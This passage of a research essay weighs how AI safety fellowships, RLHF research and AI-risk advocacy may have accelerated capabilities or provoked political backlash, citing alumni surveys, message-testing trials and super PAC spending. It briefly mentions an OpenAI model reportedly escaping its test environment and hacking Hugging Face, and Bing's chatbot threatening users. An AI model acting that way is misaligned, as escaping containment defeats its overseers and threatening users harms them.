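Most of the published figures come from the programs themselves. The most detailed are in *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), a survey of alumni of the first four MATS programs. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives newer totals, and 80,000 Hours repeats a figure for BlueDot's courses. An informal count uses the profiles of alumni from nine fellowships rather than survey responses.

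| Figures | People covered | In safety work | In capabilities or similar work | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni | 78% | 1.4% | The 54% who didn't answer |
| MATS totals, 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | About 80% | Not given | Later cohorts |
| Count of nine fellowships | 647 alumni | No firm figure | 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams | Capabilities staff at other companies |
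| BlueDot | More than 7,000 people | Nearly 1,000 | Not given | Everyone without a full-time safety job |

The 1.4% of alumni with capabilities jobs in the MATS survey is one person. Two more replied too late to be included in the statistics, but MATS lists all three. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was at an incubator for startups that are supposed to improve AI safety. The person at the incubator probably shouldn't be counted as working on capabilities.

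More than 80 alumni never replied, and people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form from their old fellowship. The share of all alumni working on capabilities is about 7% if a tenth of the nonrespondents do such work, and about 15% if a quarter do.

Newer data suggest that the survey was indeed too favorable. It implied about 35 safety jobs for each capabilities job, but MATS's later career records put the ratio at eight to one. Combined with the 80% of alumni who work in safety, that would mean about 10% work on capabilities. (MATS gives no breakdown of the remaining 20%. In an announcement to a mailing list for language researchers, it made clear that the 80% covers only people who finished before 2025.)

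None of these figures shows how many alumni work for frontier labs. MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and got 123 replies. The results include a "frontier lab" column, with shares from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. But between 83% and 100% of the same people are also listed as working for AI safety organizations, and the analysis doesn't define the boundary between the two categories. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni.

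The 4.5% from the nine fellowships is about 30 people. Some of them may do policy or operations work, which isn't direct capabilities work. The person who made the count sorted the profiles quickly and partly by eye, so the figure is rough.

Between 5% and 15% seems a reasonable estimate of the share of alumni from a technical fellowship like MATS who work on capabilities. Programs are growing quickly, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that they will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. A tenth of those would be 200 people. Not all 200 could be attributed to the fellowships, because some would have gone into AI anyway. But one MATS respondent wrote that without the program they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and that it was unclear whether this was a good thing.

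### Recruits who founded companies

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced a company called Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and had received much of its money from funders worried about AI risk. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practice ordinary computer jobs, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Some of Epoch AI's supporters felt that they had paid to train a team that was now trying to speed up the AI development they feared.

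The founders had come to believe that automating the economy sooner would be good, so they didn't see starting Mechanize as a betrayal. How much Epoch AI contributed to the company depends on what they would have done without it. They were capable and strongly interested in AI, so they might well have ended up in the industry anyway, but Epoch AI gave them several years to develop their ideas together and a reputation that helped them raise money. Other startups sell similar training environments to the labs, so AI progress would probably have been only slightly slower without Mechanize.

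Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which invests in chip production, is a less obvious case. Aschenbrenner had been on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI much smarter than humans, and the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, once worked at Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute. Some readers commenting on *What just happened?* objected to treating Aschenbrenner as a safety person, because he openly wants the United States to build powerful AI quickly. But if safety organizations trained him and gave him his reputation, an estimate of their effects should include what he did with that training and reputation, whatever his views.

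MATS counts founding a company as a success, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these startups is Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Others sell products, and nobody has published figures on how much those products help the labs build stronger models.

### How RLHF went from safety research to ChatGPT

After pretraining, a language model can only continue text. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF is a way to turn such a model into an assistant, and OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, which it released in early 2022.

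OpenAI first hired people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step that researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained another model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B get scores *a* and *b*, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

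1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to earn higher scores. It added a penalty for differing too much from the imitation-trained version, so that the model couldn't earn them by writing strange text that the reward model happened to score highly.

The researchers behind this method were mostly trying to make AI safe. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI wanted people to be able to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to judge unaided, and learning from simple ratings was supposed to be the first step. They started with simulated agents learning simple behaviors and then moved on to language models. In Ngo's view, the promised next step more or less never came, and very little in the papers differs from what a far-sighted person trying to maximize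 capabilities would have done. When the models wouldn't follow instructions, Geoffrey Irving recalled, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". (Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this.)

WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, came next in Ngo's account. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was leading the work by 2021. Ngo, who had just joined the company, remembers Schulman presenting it partly as a safety project, because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined for that reason. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI but not on WebGPT, says he argued at the time that this reasoning was obviously bad.

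DeepMind was doing similar work. Irving had moved there and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said that the raw models weren't compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Sparrow later contributed to Gemini, Google's main line of models.

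Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic was building the assistant in order to have something to align. A later paper applied RLHF to the assistant.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Ngo, it inherited much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". So by then, people who had gone into AI to make it safe had helped build chatbots at all three companies. This is why Ngo rejects the excuse that someone else would have built them.

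### How much RLHF mattered

Christiano still defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but he doesn't think all RLHF research is good or that progress on RLHF is the same as progress on alignment. Apart from the overhang argument, his main defense is that RLHF made little commercial difference. He wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well and that other makeshift techniques can fix the obvious problems. Ngo quotes him as believing that ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

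Ngo's main evidence against this is that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A little extra training more than made up for the model being over 100 times smaller.

But the result only refutes Christiano if the larger model had already learned to imitate good answers. *What just happened?* includes a bracketed note that it had, but this seems to be a mistake. OpenAI's paper compares InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3, which had no training on the human examples. The figure that Ngo cites does include a fine-tuned model of the same size as GPT-3, as the baseline for the other models. InstructGPT had gone through both imitation and RLHF, so the comparison shows that the two together improved ratings more than a hundredfold increase in size did, but not how much RLHF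 added. The same paper does find that raters preferred models with RLHF to imitation-only models of equal size, so RLHF added something.

Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, suggested another problem. The small model had trained on the preferences of OpenAI's raters, so it may have been unusually good at pleasing them. This worry is partly answered by OpenAI's finding that raters who supplied no training data had similar preferences, but those raters were working for the same company on the same kind of task. Ngo conceded in the replies that overfitting could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He said he mainly objected to Christiano writing about the effects of RLHF without discussing this result.

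Hassabis's remark is better evidence for Ngo's view, because it comes from a rival who had expected the opposite. Ngo also points to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which he says had no RLHF. It became notorious for threatening users and declaring love to them. If so, an assistant could attract huge attention without RLHF, but this one was a much worse product.

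One reply to Christiano estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credited most of that effect to RLHF. That sum is about 4% of corporate investment in AI in 2022. Another reply argued that RLHF would have arrived without Christiano. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and GPT-3's success would have drawn him to language models anyway, so his team would probably have done the same thing or something equally good.

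This last argument is persuasive about whether RLHF would have happened, but less so about when. Rating answers is a fairly simple idea, and several groups had the skills to try it. But getting it to work on large models took years of engineering, much of it by safety researchers. If none of them had worked on it, a chatbot as good as ChatGPT might have come several months to a year later. An estimate of OpenAI's effect on timelines that already includes ChatGPT shouldn't add this delay, because that would count the same acceleration twice.

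It is also hard to say the researchers should have known better. A reader reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, who is hard to impress, had praised a follow-up paper that used RLHF to summarize text. Yudkowsky liked that its researchers had predicted the model would get worse if they trained it too hard toward a high score, and had then measured how much worse it got. Ngo said this shifted him a bit toward thinking RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

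### What safety got in return

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, goes further than most defenders of the field and says that "all safety work is capabilities work". He explained why in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. People like to compare capabilities work to building a faster engine for a plane, and safety work to steering it. Kidd argued that once passengers see that the plane will land where they want, they get on board and ask for a faster engine. He thinks safety research could avoid this only if it happened in secret, in a lab with huge resources and perfectly loyal staff.

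He is "50-50" on RLHF itself. He doubts that safety researchers could have done much with an extra year or two before ChatGPT, because there were so few of them. He also points out that some useful experiments need capable models. For example, researchers couldn't test whether a debate between two AI systems would help a human judge until AI systems could debate.

Sam Marks of Anthropic also defended RLHF in the discussion under *What just happened?*. He argued that researchers testing a more ambitious method, such as debate, have to compare it with RLHF to tell whether the debates helped or only the human ratings that came with them. He thinks today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, partly because of safety work. He accepts that Ngo may be right about the acceleration, and says he should change what he does if this kind of work has made things worse overall.

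### Whether the labs needed these recruits

If a lab can't hire someone from a safety program, it will hire someone else, so the recruit's effect is only the difference between the two, which makes most individual hires look harmless. But 80,000 Hours argues that in AI safety the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next one, and anyone who accepts this can't assume that everyone at a frontier lab is interchangeable. The difference is probably smaller at the labs, which pay more and have more applicants. But the candidate who loses the job will usually find another one in AI, and the industry then has one more researcher than it would have had without the recruit.

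Another reply is that safety recruits are a tiny part of the industry. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven, which is an improvement if safety depends on the balance between the two groups. But if safety depends mostly on how many years people have to prepare, the program has made the capabilities workforce 5% larger, and the new safety researchers have to achieve enough to make up for the lost time. Real programs seem to send a much smaller share of people into capabilities, and Bergal expects them to accelerate AI only slightly because it already attracts so much outside money and interest.

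Averages may also hide the most important people. Christiano, Irving and Schulman would barely change a count of jobs, and a placement survey at the time would have recorded Christiano and Irving as safety researchers.

### Safety work that companies would have paid for

Safety work is often good for business too, and RLHF is an extreme case. Some people in the field argue that such work achieves almost nothing for safety, because companies would have done it anyway. Safety research protects a company's brand and prevents lawsuits, so the company should keep funding it until the next dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If outsiders then do some of the same work for free, the company can cut its own spending by that amount.

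If a company wants $100 million worth of commercially useful safety work and a charity pays for $10 million of it, the company spends only $90 million and will probably put some of the $10 million it saves into capabilities. The total amount of safety work doesn't change. If the charity publishes its results, every other company that can use them saves money too.

Marks, who works at a lab, gives some support to this. He says that alignment work on commercial products often competes for the same staff as capabilities work, because managers can assign it to researchers who aren't especially motivated by safety. There is also evidence that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, according to one of its researchers in the discussion under Ngo's essay. A better score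 on such a benchmark may just mean that the model is more capable overall.

Companies don't adjust their budgets as neatly as this argument assumes. They may overlook useful work or do it late. People who care about catastrophic risk may also do the work better than people who only need to satisfy a manager, and they are less likely to hide a problem instead of solving it. The argument also doesn't apply to research that no company has a commercial reason to fund, such as methods for verifying that countries comply with an AI treaty.

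This argument applies to harms as well as benefits. If OpenAI would soon have developed RLHF without safety researchers, those researchers did little to accelerate AI, but they also deserve little credit for making chatbots better behaved.

Some people add that safety work can prevent the small, visible failures that would persuade governments to act. This is possible, but the argument depends on guesses about how politicians will react to accidents that haven't happened, and it could excuse a lot of carelessness. Anyone making an estimate should probably leave this effect out unless there is evidence for it in a particular case.

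### Testing where a program sends people

Oliver Habryka's test for a program is whether its recruits end up rewarded for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand it. Placement figures don't measure this. MATS's 80% counts safety jobs at frontier labs the same as those at independent research groups, but someone at a lab can easily be moved to a more commercial project, and has colleagues and stock options that make the move attractive. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can offer people millions of dollars. Jan Kulveit, who works at a research group in Prague, thinks that most people under this kind of pressure gradually come to see the better-paid work as helpful, rather than knowingly selling out.

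Resisting can hurt a group, as it did Kulveit's own. In early 2023 its members discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. They decided not to publish or pursue these ideas and continued their theoretical work. He says the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money (its funding has since improved), and that people get no credit for holding back.

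But the test can be too strict. Daniel Kokotajlo would have failed Habryka's test when OpenAI hired him, but he left because he no longer trusted the company and became one of the best-known critics of the race to build powerful AI. People listen to him partly because he worked there. Ngo, who also left OpenAI, thinks that confronting the company's politics taught him and Kokotajlo something, but that most safety researchers there became worse at dealing with such pressures. Kokotajlo's example is therefore a poor reason to send many more people there.

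To apply the test properly, a program would have to record each person's employer and team and check again every few years, using public profiles for those who don't reply. It would also need to know what they would have done without the program. MATS is in a good position to find out. It reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and roughly 600 reached the last stage, where mentors chose among them. It made about 120 offers. The other 480 or so resemble the fellows in many ways, and those who narrowly missed out would be the most useful comparison group. If they go into capabilities work as often as the fellows do, MATS probably isn't adding to the labs' supply of researchers. If they do so much less often, MATS should count the difference as a negative effect when it estimates its impact.

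## Measuring political backlash and polarization

The founders, investors and recruits described so far believed at least some of what advocates told them, but advocacy can also do harm through people who reject it. A voter may find talk of extinction silly and stop listening to anyone who wants AI regulated. A politician may avoid the issue of AI because it looks like the other party's cause, and a company that would lose money from new rules may pay to defeat the people proposing them.

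People tend to use "backlash" for several different outcomes, including cases where a message had no effect. Imagine a state where 40% of voters support an AI law before a campaign. If 40% still support it afterwards, the campaign wasted its money but did no other damage. If support has dropped to 37%, the campaign backfired, and more of it would probably make things worse. If support has risen to 45% but legislators drop the bill because companies have threatened to fund their opponents, the campaign persuaded voters but failed to get the law passed. An estimate that lumps these outcomes together will be unreliable, because there is good evidence for some of them and hardly any for others.

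### Messages that fail to move people

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how to get the public to care about AI risk, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

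Asking people to pick the best and worst messages is a good way to rank them, but it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message did any harm. If a message gains a point each time someone picks it as best and loses one each time someone picks it as worst, every question adds one point and subtracts one, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Some of them have to be negative, even if every message makes people keener to act.

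Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, set out to measure more directly how willing people are to act. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes a plan to give people texts about different harms, then record what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. The Lab ran the trial in Britain in March 2026, with 3,467 adults and eleven harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

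The two tests gave different results for jobs, which came first in America but did only moderately well in Britain. The countries may differ, but people are also poor judges of what would get them to act. In Seismic's own focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Social Change Lab likewise found that the harm people raise first isn't the one most likely to make them act, and that anger predicted action but anxiety didn't.

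Extinction ranked last in both tests. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The claim about death is the least certain, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic result of the theory behind it. It is also the only one of the three that clearly predicts people will push back against a warning rather than ignore it.

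A lack of familiar examples may matter more. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also suggests this. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious, an American research firm, held separate sessions for liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

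In August, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with the story of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable, but it also changed other parts of the script between rounds and reports neither the number of participants nor a comparison group. The idea is promising enough to test in a proper trial.

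### Whether any message turned people against the cause

None of these results shows that a warning left people more hostile to AI safety than people who saw no warning. Even a message that ranks last among eleven can improve attitudes slightly. To show that a warning increased hostility, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either the warning or something unrelated, and find worse attitudes among those who read the warning.

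In the largest relevant experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three preregistered studies. Some headlines described a possible AI catastrophe, and others described AI's present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias. This suggests that warnings don't backfire in at least one way that critics feared, although someone can worry more about AI and still dislike the people campaigning against it.

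People who go to hear the whole argument seem to shift their views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. But the audience chose to attend and started at 50%, which makes it very different from the general public. The survey also had no control group, so some people may have given higher answers afterwards because they could tell what the speaker hoped for.

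A trial on protest rights shows how a weakly persuasive message can be mistaken for one that backfires. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 British adults, and gave another group an unrelated text. Two of the five, including the one campaigners use most, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did. Yet all five made people's attitudes to protest rights more favorable. If the study had only ranked the five messages by willingness to act, readers might have concluded that the bottom two did harm.

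A small backfire could still go unnoticed. If a trial divides 3,467 people evenly among eleven texts and an unrelated one, each group has about 289 people. If a quarter of them sign a petition, chance alone can easily make two groups differ by several points, so researchers can be reasonably sure only of differences larger than about 7 points. They would probably not detect the effect of a text that put off 3 people in every 100, though the margin is smaller for actions that few people take.

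These experiments also test a single reading of a message, while a real campaign lasts for years and faces opponents who respond. For an ordinary message to the general public, zero is a reasonable central estimate of backfire, with a range of a few points either side. For a group that already distrusts the messenger, such as conservatives hearing from technology executives, the range should allow for more backfire, though the evidence for this is mild. The conservatives in Engagious' first round doubted the catastrophe argument but supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a way to shut AI systems down in a crisis.

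### Views by party

AI risk would be harder to reduce if opinions about it split along party lines, because federal laws usually need votes from both parties. So far ordinary Americans are not very divided. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats in 2021. Gallup found in 2025 that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

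The parties differed more over who should regulate AI. In another Pew survey that year, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Donald Trump was president at the time, so the gap may reflect opinions of him more than of AI.

International evidence fits the same pattern. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People preferred safety to innovation, and whether they placed themselves on the left or right made no difference to their choices. But only 2,012 of the participants were American, so the combined result could hide a split in the United States.

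The agreement may also be shallow. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, wants advocates to change that. Doing so could be risky, because people often take their opinions on an unfamiliar subject from their party once the subject is important enough for the party to have a position. Polls taken before then can't show whether the agreement will last.

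Critics inside and outside the movement say that it leans left and has neglected conservatives, making a split more likely. Effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the field grew, does lean left. In its 2019 survey, about seven in ten members placed themselves on the left or center-left, and only a few percent on the right. In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, applies the criticism to organizations. Leicht argues that current messages can't reach both parties equally well, and that a candidate on the right may listen to a donor worried about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment.

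The usual reply is that any prominent issue becomes partisan in the United States, whoever raises it. Climate change is the most common example. In the late 1990s nearly half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Al Gore, a Democrat, had become the best-known climate campaigner by then, but fossil fuel companies had also funded years of opposition, and Republican politicians had their own reasons to dislike regulation. So the case is consistent with both the critics' account and the reply.

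AI hasn't followed the same path so far. Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and the activist Steve Bannon have attacked AI companies as fiercely as critics on the left. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The conservatives who spoke to Engagious in 2026 distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation grudgingly, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some of the men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of those who did supported a binding international agreement. Advocates who assume that conservatives oppose regulation may miss this support because they don't ask about it.

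Whether polarization counts as a harm depends partly on whose support a law needs. Suppose a campaign raises support for an AI law by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 among Republicans, and the parties are the same size. Average support rises by 3 points, and the gap between the parties grows by 14. In a legislature that Democrats control, the campaign has probably helped. If the law needs ten Republican senators, the loss among Republicans may matter more than the gain among Democrats, and someone who measured only average support would miss this. A wider gap is not always a harm, though. If support had risen by 14 points among Democrats and stayed the same among Republicans, the gap would have grown just as much without any loss of Republican support.

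### How the industry organized

The best-documented political effect is organized opposition, which grew after advocates began to sponsor bills. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought it in 2024, arguing that it would hold back startups and freely available models. Democrats were on both sides. The legislator who introduced the bill was a Democrat, as were Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

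Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI. People who wanted stronger rules set up a rival network called Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

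In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. In an order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

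States have mostly continued to regulate AI despite the opposition. New York's governor signed Bores's bill within weeks of the order, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's weaker law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring annual independent audits. But the opposition probably helped weaken the laws that passed in California and New York, and an estimate of the backlash should include that loss.

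In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favoring safety had done well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. If the industry's super PACs were meant to frighten politicians away from regulating AI, they hadn't succeeded by then. But the election may also have made polarization more likely, because a law passed mainly by Democrats could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

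### The danger of overreach

Leicht wrote *The Flood* before those elections, when AI companies were about to go public and make their employees rich. Many of these employees were expected to spend some of the money on politics. He thinks this money could do a lot of good but will provoke opposition if it all goes through a few organizations with the same contacts and opinions. Opponents can easily identify such a group, raise money against it and warn politicians to stay away.

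Leicht's main example is Bores's campaign in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First spent heavily to elect Bores, and Leading the Future to stop him. The attacks made Bores better known, but Micah Lasher, the favorite from the start, won the Democratic primary. Leicht writes that $19 million was not enough to elect an appealing champion of AI safety. He also reports that fights like this have led congressional leaders to advise members not to take a position on AI. This would be a serious hidden harm, since advocates rarely find out about allies who decided to stay silent.

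Leicht thinks that opponents can often cancel out a campaign for much less than it cost. Suppose they answer each dollar with *r* dollars, and that each of theirs does *k* times as much as one of the advocates'. The campaign then has a net effect, per dollar, of

1 − *rk*.

If opponents spend 50 cents for every dollar the campaign spends and their money is twice as effective, the net effect is zero. If their money is three times as effective, the campaign has done harm. The ratio of opposing spending to campaign spending, *r*, should include only the spending that the campaign provoked, so if opponents had already decided to spend the money, *r* is zero. One primary isn't enough to estimate *r* or the relative effectiveness of the opponents' money, but researchers could try to estimate both across many races by recording who spent first and how quickly the other side responded.

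Leicht's other example is Lori Trahan, a potential ally. In 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft federal law that would have adopted the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI and made them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention the safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. Leicht worries that a politician with new ideas about AI safety will now expect a reprimand and a critical advertisement.

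He concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway and that the groups had reasons for what they did. They expected a better deal later, and their allies, including labor unions and child safety campaigners, would never have accepted this one. After the midterms, that expectation looks more reasonable than it did when he wrote. Supporters of a single strategy also argue that scattered groups can't win hard fights, and that Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, so money spent elsewhere does little.

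Leicht would prefer many independent groups, including some that appeal to national security conservatives and some that favor free markets in everything except frontier safety. He accepts that these groups would sometimes work against each other. But giving the same people new labels wouldn't be enough. In an earlier essay, he warned that people will quickly notice if a head of AI security asks Congress for what the head of AI safety used to want.

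### Whether advocates provoked the industry

The strongest reply to Leicht is that the companies were defending their own interests and would have fought any costly regulation. In the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, and its affiliates spent about $130 million supporting friendly candidates and attacking critics. The industry's wealth and fear of regulation were enough to prompt that spending, even though nobody had been warning voters that cryptocurrency would kill them.

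The timing also suggests that a political fight was coming before SB 1047 was introduced. Two months earlier, in December 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would back candidates who favored new technology. But the announcement followed the open letters of 2023, so advocates may still have influenced the firm. Much of what the industry disliked had little to do with AI risk advocates. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from faked images to hiring. Trump's December 2025 order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

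But the industry chose some targets because of AI risk advocacy. Bores became Leading the Future's first opponent after sponsoring a law on catastrophic risk, and Sacks complained about fear. Advocates therefore probably affected where the industry spent its money more than how much it raised. Hypothetically, if companies would have raised $100 million of the $125 million to fight other AI laws, advocates provoked the remaining $25 million. Company documents or interviews with donors would help to establish the real figure.

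Even when advocates certainly provoked opposition, it may not have caused lasting harm. Companies fought SB 1047 because it was proposed, but the bill's defeat left California about where it would have been without it. Any lasting harm would have come from the fight's later effects, such as a permanent lobbying operation or legislators who had learned to avoid the subject. An estimator who uses a realistic chance of a bill passing has already accounted for the opposition to that bill, and should add only the opposition's effects on later bills.

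### Comparing places with and without advocates

Researchers could better estimate how much backlash and polarization AI risk advocacy causes by comparing states where advocates have organized with similar states where they haven't. They would record the gap between the parties in support for AI regulation, the AI industry's political spending, and the number of legislators from each party who sponsor AI bills, before and after advocates arrive. This would separate the effect of advocacy from the tendency of any prominent issue to become partisan.

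| | Party gap before | Party gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with organized advocates | 4 points | 14 points | +10 |
| Similar states without them | 3 points | 9 points | +6 |

Polarization grew by 10 points in the states with advocates and by 6 points elsewhere, so 4 points is a better estimate of the advocates' effect than 10.

Climate campaigners have tried a simple version of this. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) examined British constituencies where volunteers had shown a film about climate and nature. Each additional screening was associated with 17% higher odds, in any given week, that the local member of Parliament would sign the campaign's pledge, so five screenings were associated with about 2.2 times the odds. But volunteers probably hold more screenings where people already care about the climate,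 and representatives of those places might have signed anyway. The study also counted only favorable outcomes. A test for backlash would also need to count petitions against the campaign and politicians who publicly opposed it.

Local opposition to data centers could help show what provokes the AI industry to spend money on politics. More than 800 groups in 49 states are fighting data centers, and in 2025 they stalled over $156 billion of planned construction. Gallup found in 2026 that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center near their community. These campaigners cost AI companies a great deal of money, but most of them talk about water, noise and electricity bills rather than extinction. If the companies spend as much per dollar at stake to defeat them as they spend against laws on catastrophic risk, then warnings about extinction probably aren't what provokes the industry. There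 is already some spending to measure, since supporters of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, filled residents' mailboxes with flyers promising investment and jobs.

Comparing data center disputes with each other would be just as useful. AI risk groups have reason to join some of them, since data centers have many opponents from both parties. Researchers could check whether Republicans drop out more often, or developers spend more, in towns where AI risk groups get involved than in towns where they don't. Social Change Lab also planned to study past movements over nuclear power, genetically modified food and biotechnology. That research could show how often a technology became partisan without a movement like AI risk advocacy.

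All these comparisons have the same weakness as the British one, because advocates choose where to work. They prefer places with sympathetic legislators, such as California and New York, where AI companies also have the most reason to lobby. National advertising also reaches the comparison states, which would make the effect of advocacy look smaller than it is. An organization planning to expand could avoid the selection problem by listing 40 suitable legislative districts, pairing similar ones, and randomly choosing which of each pair to enter first. It would still reach all 40 eventually, and by then it would have some evidence about whether its arrival had made Republicans less willing to support AI laws.

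## Assessing damage to the field's reputation

People who work on AI risk can become unwelcome through their own conduct as well as through the efforts of political opponents. Outsiders seldom know which group did what, so a congressional aide who had an irritating meeting with one group, or read about a scandal at another, may not return a call from a third. Because the groups share a reputation, each bears only part of the harm when it damages that reputation, and so has less reason to protect it than the groups have collectively.

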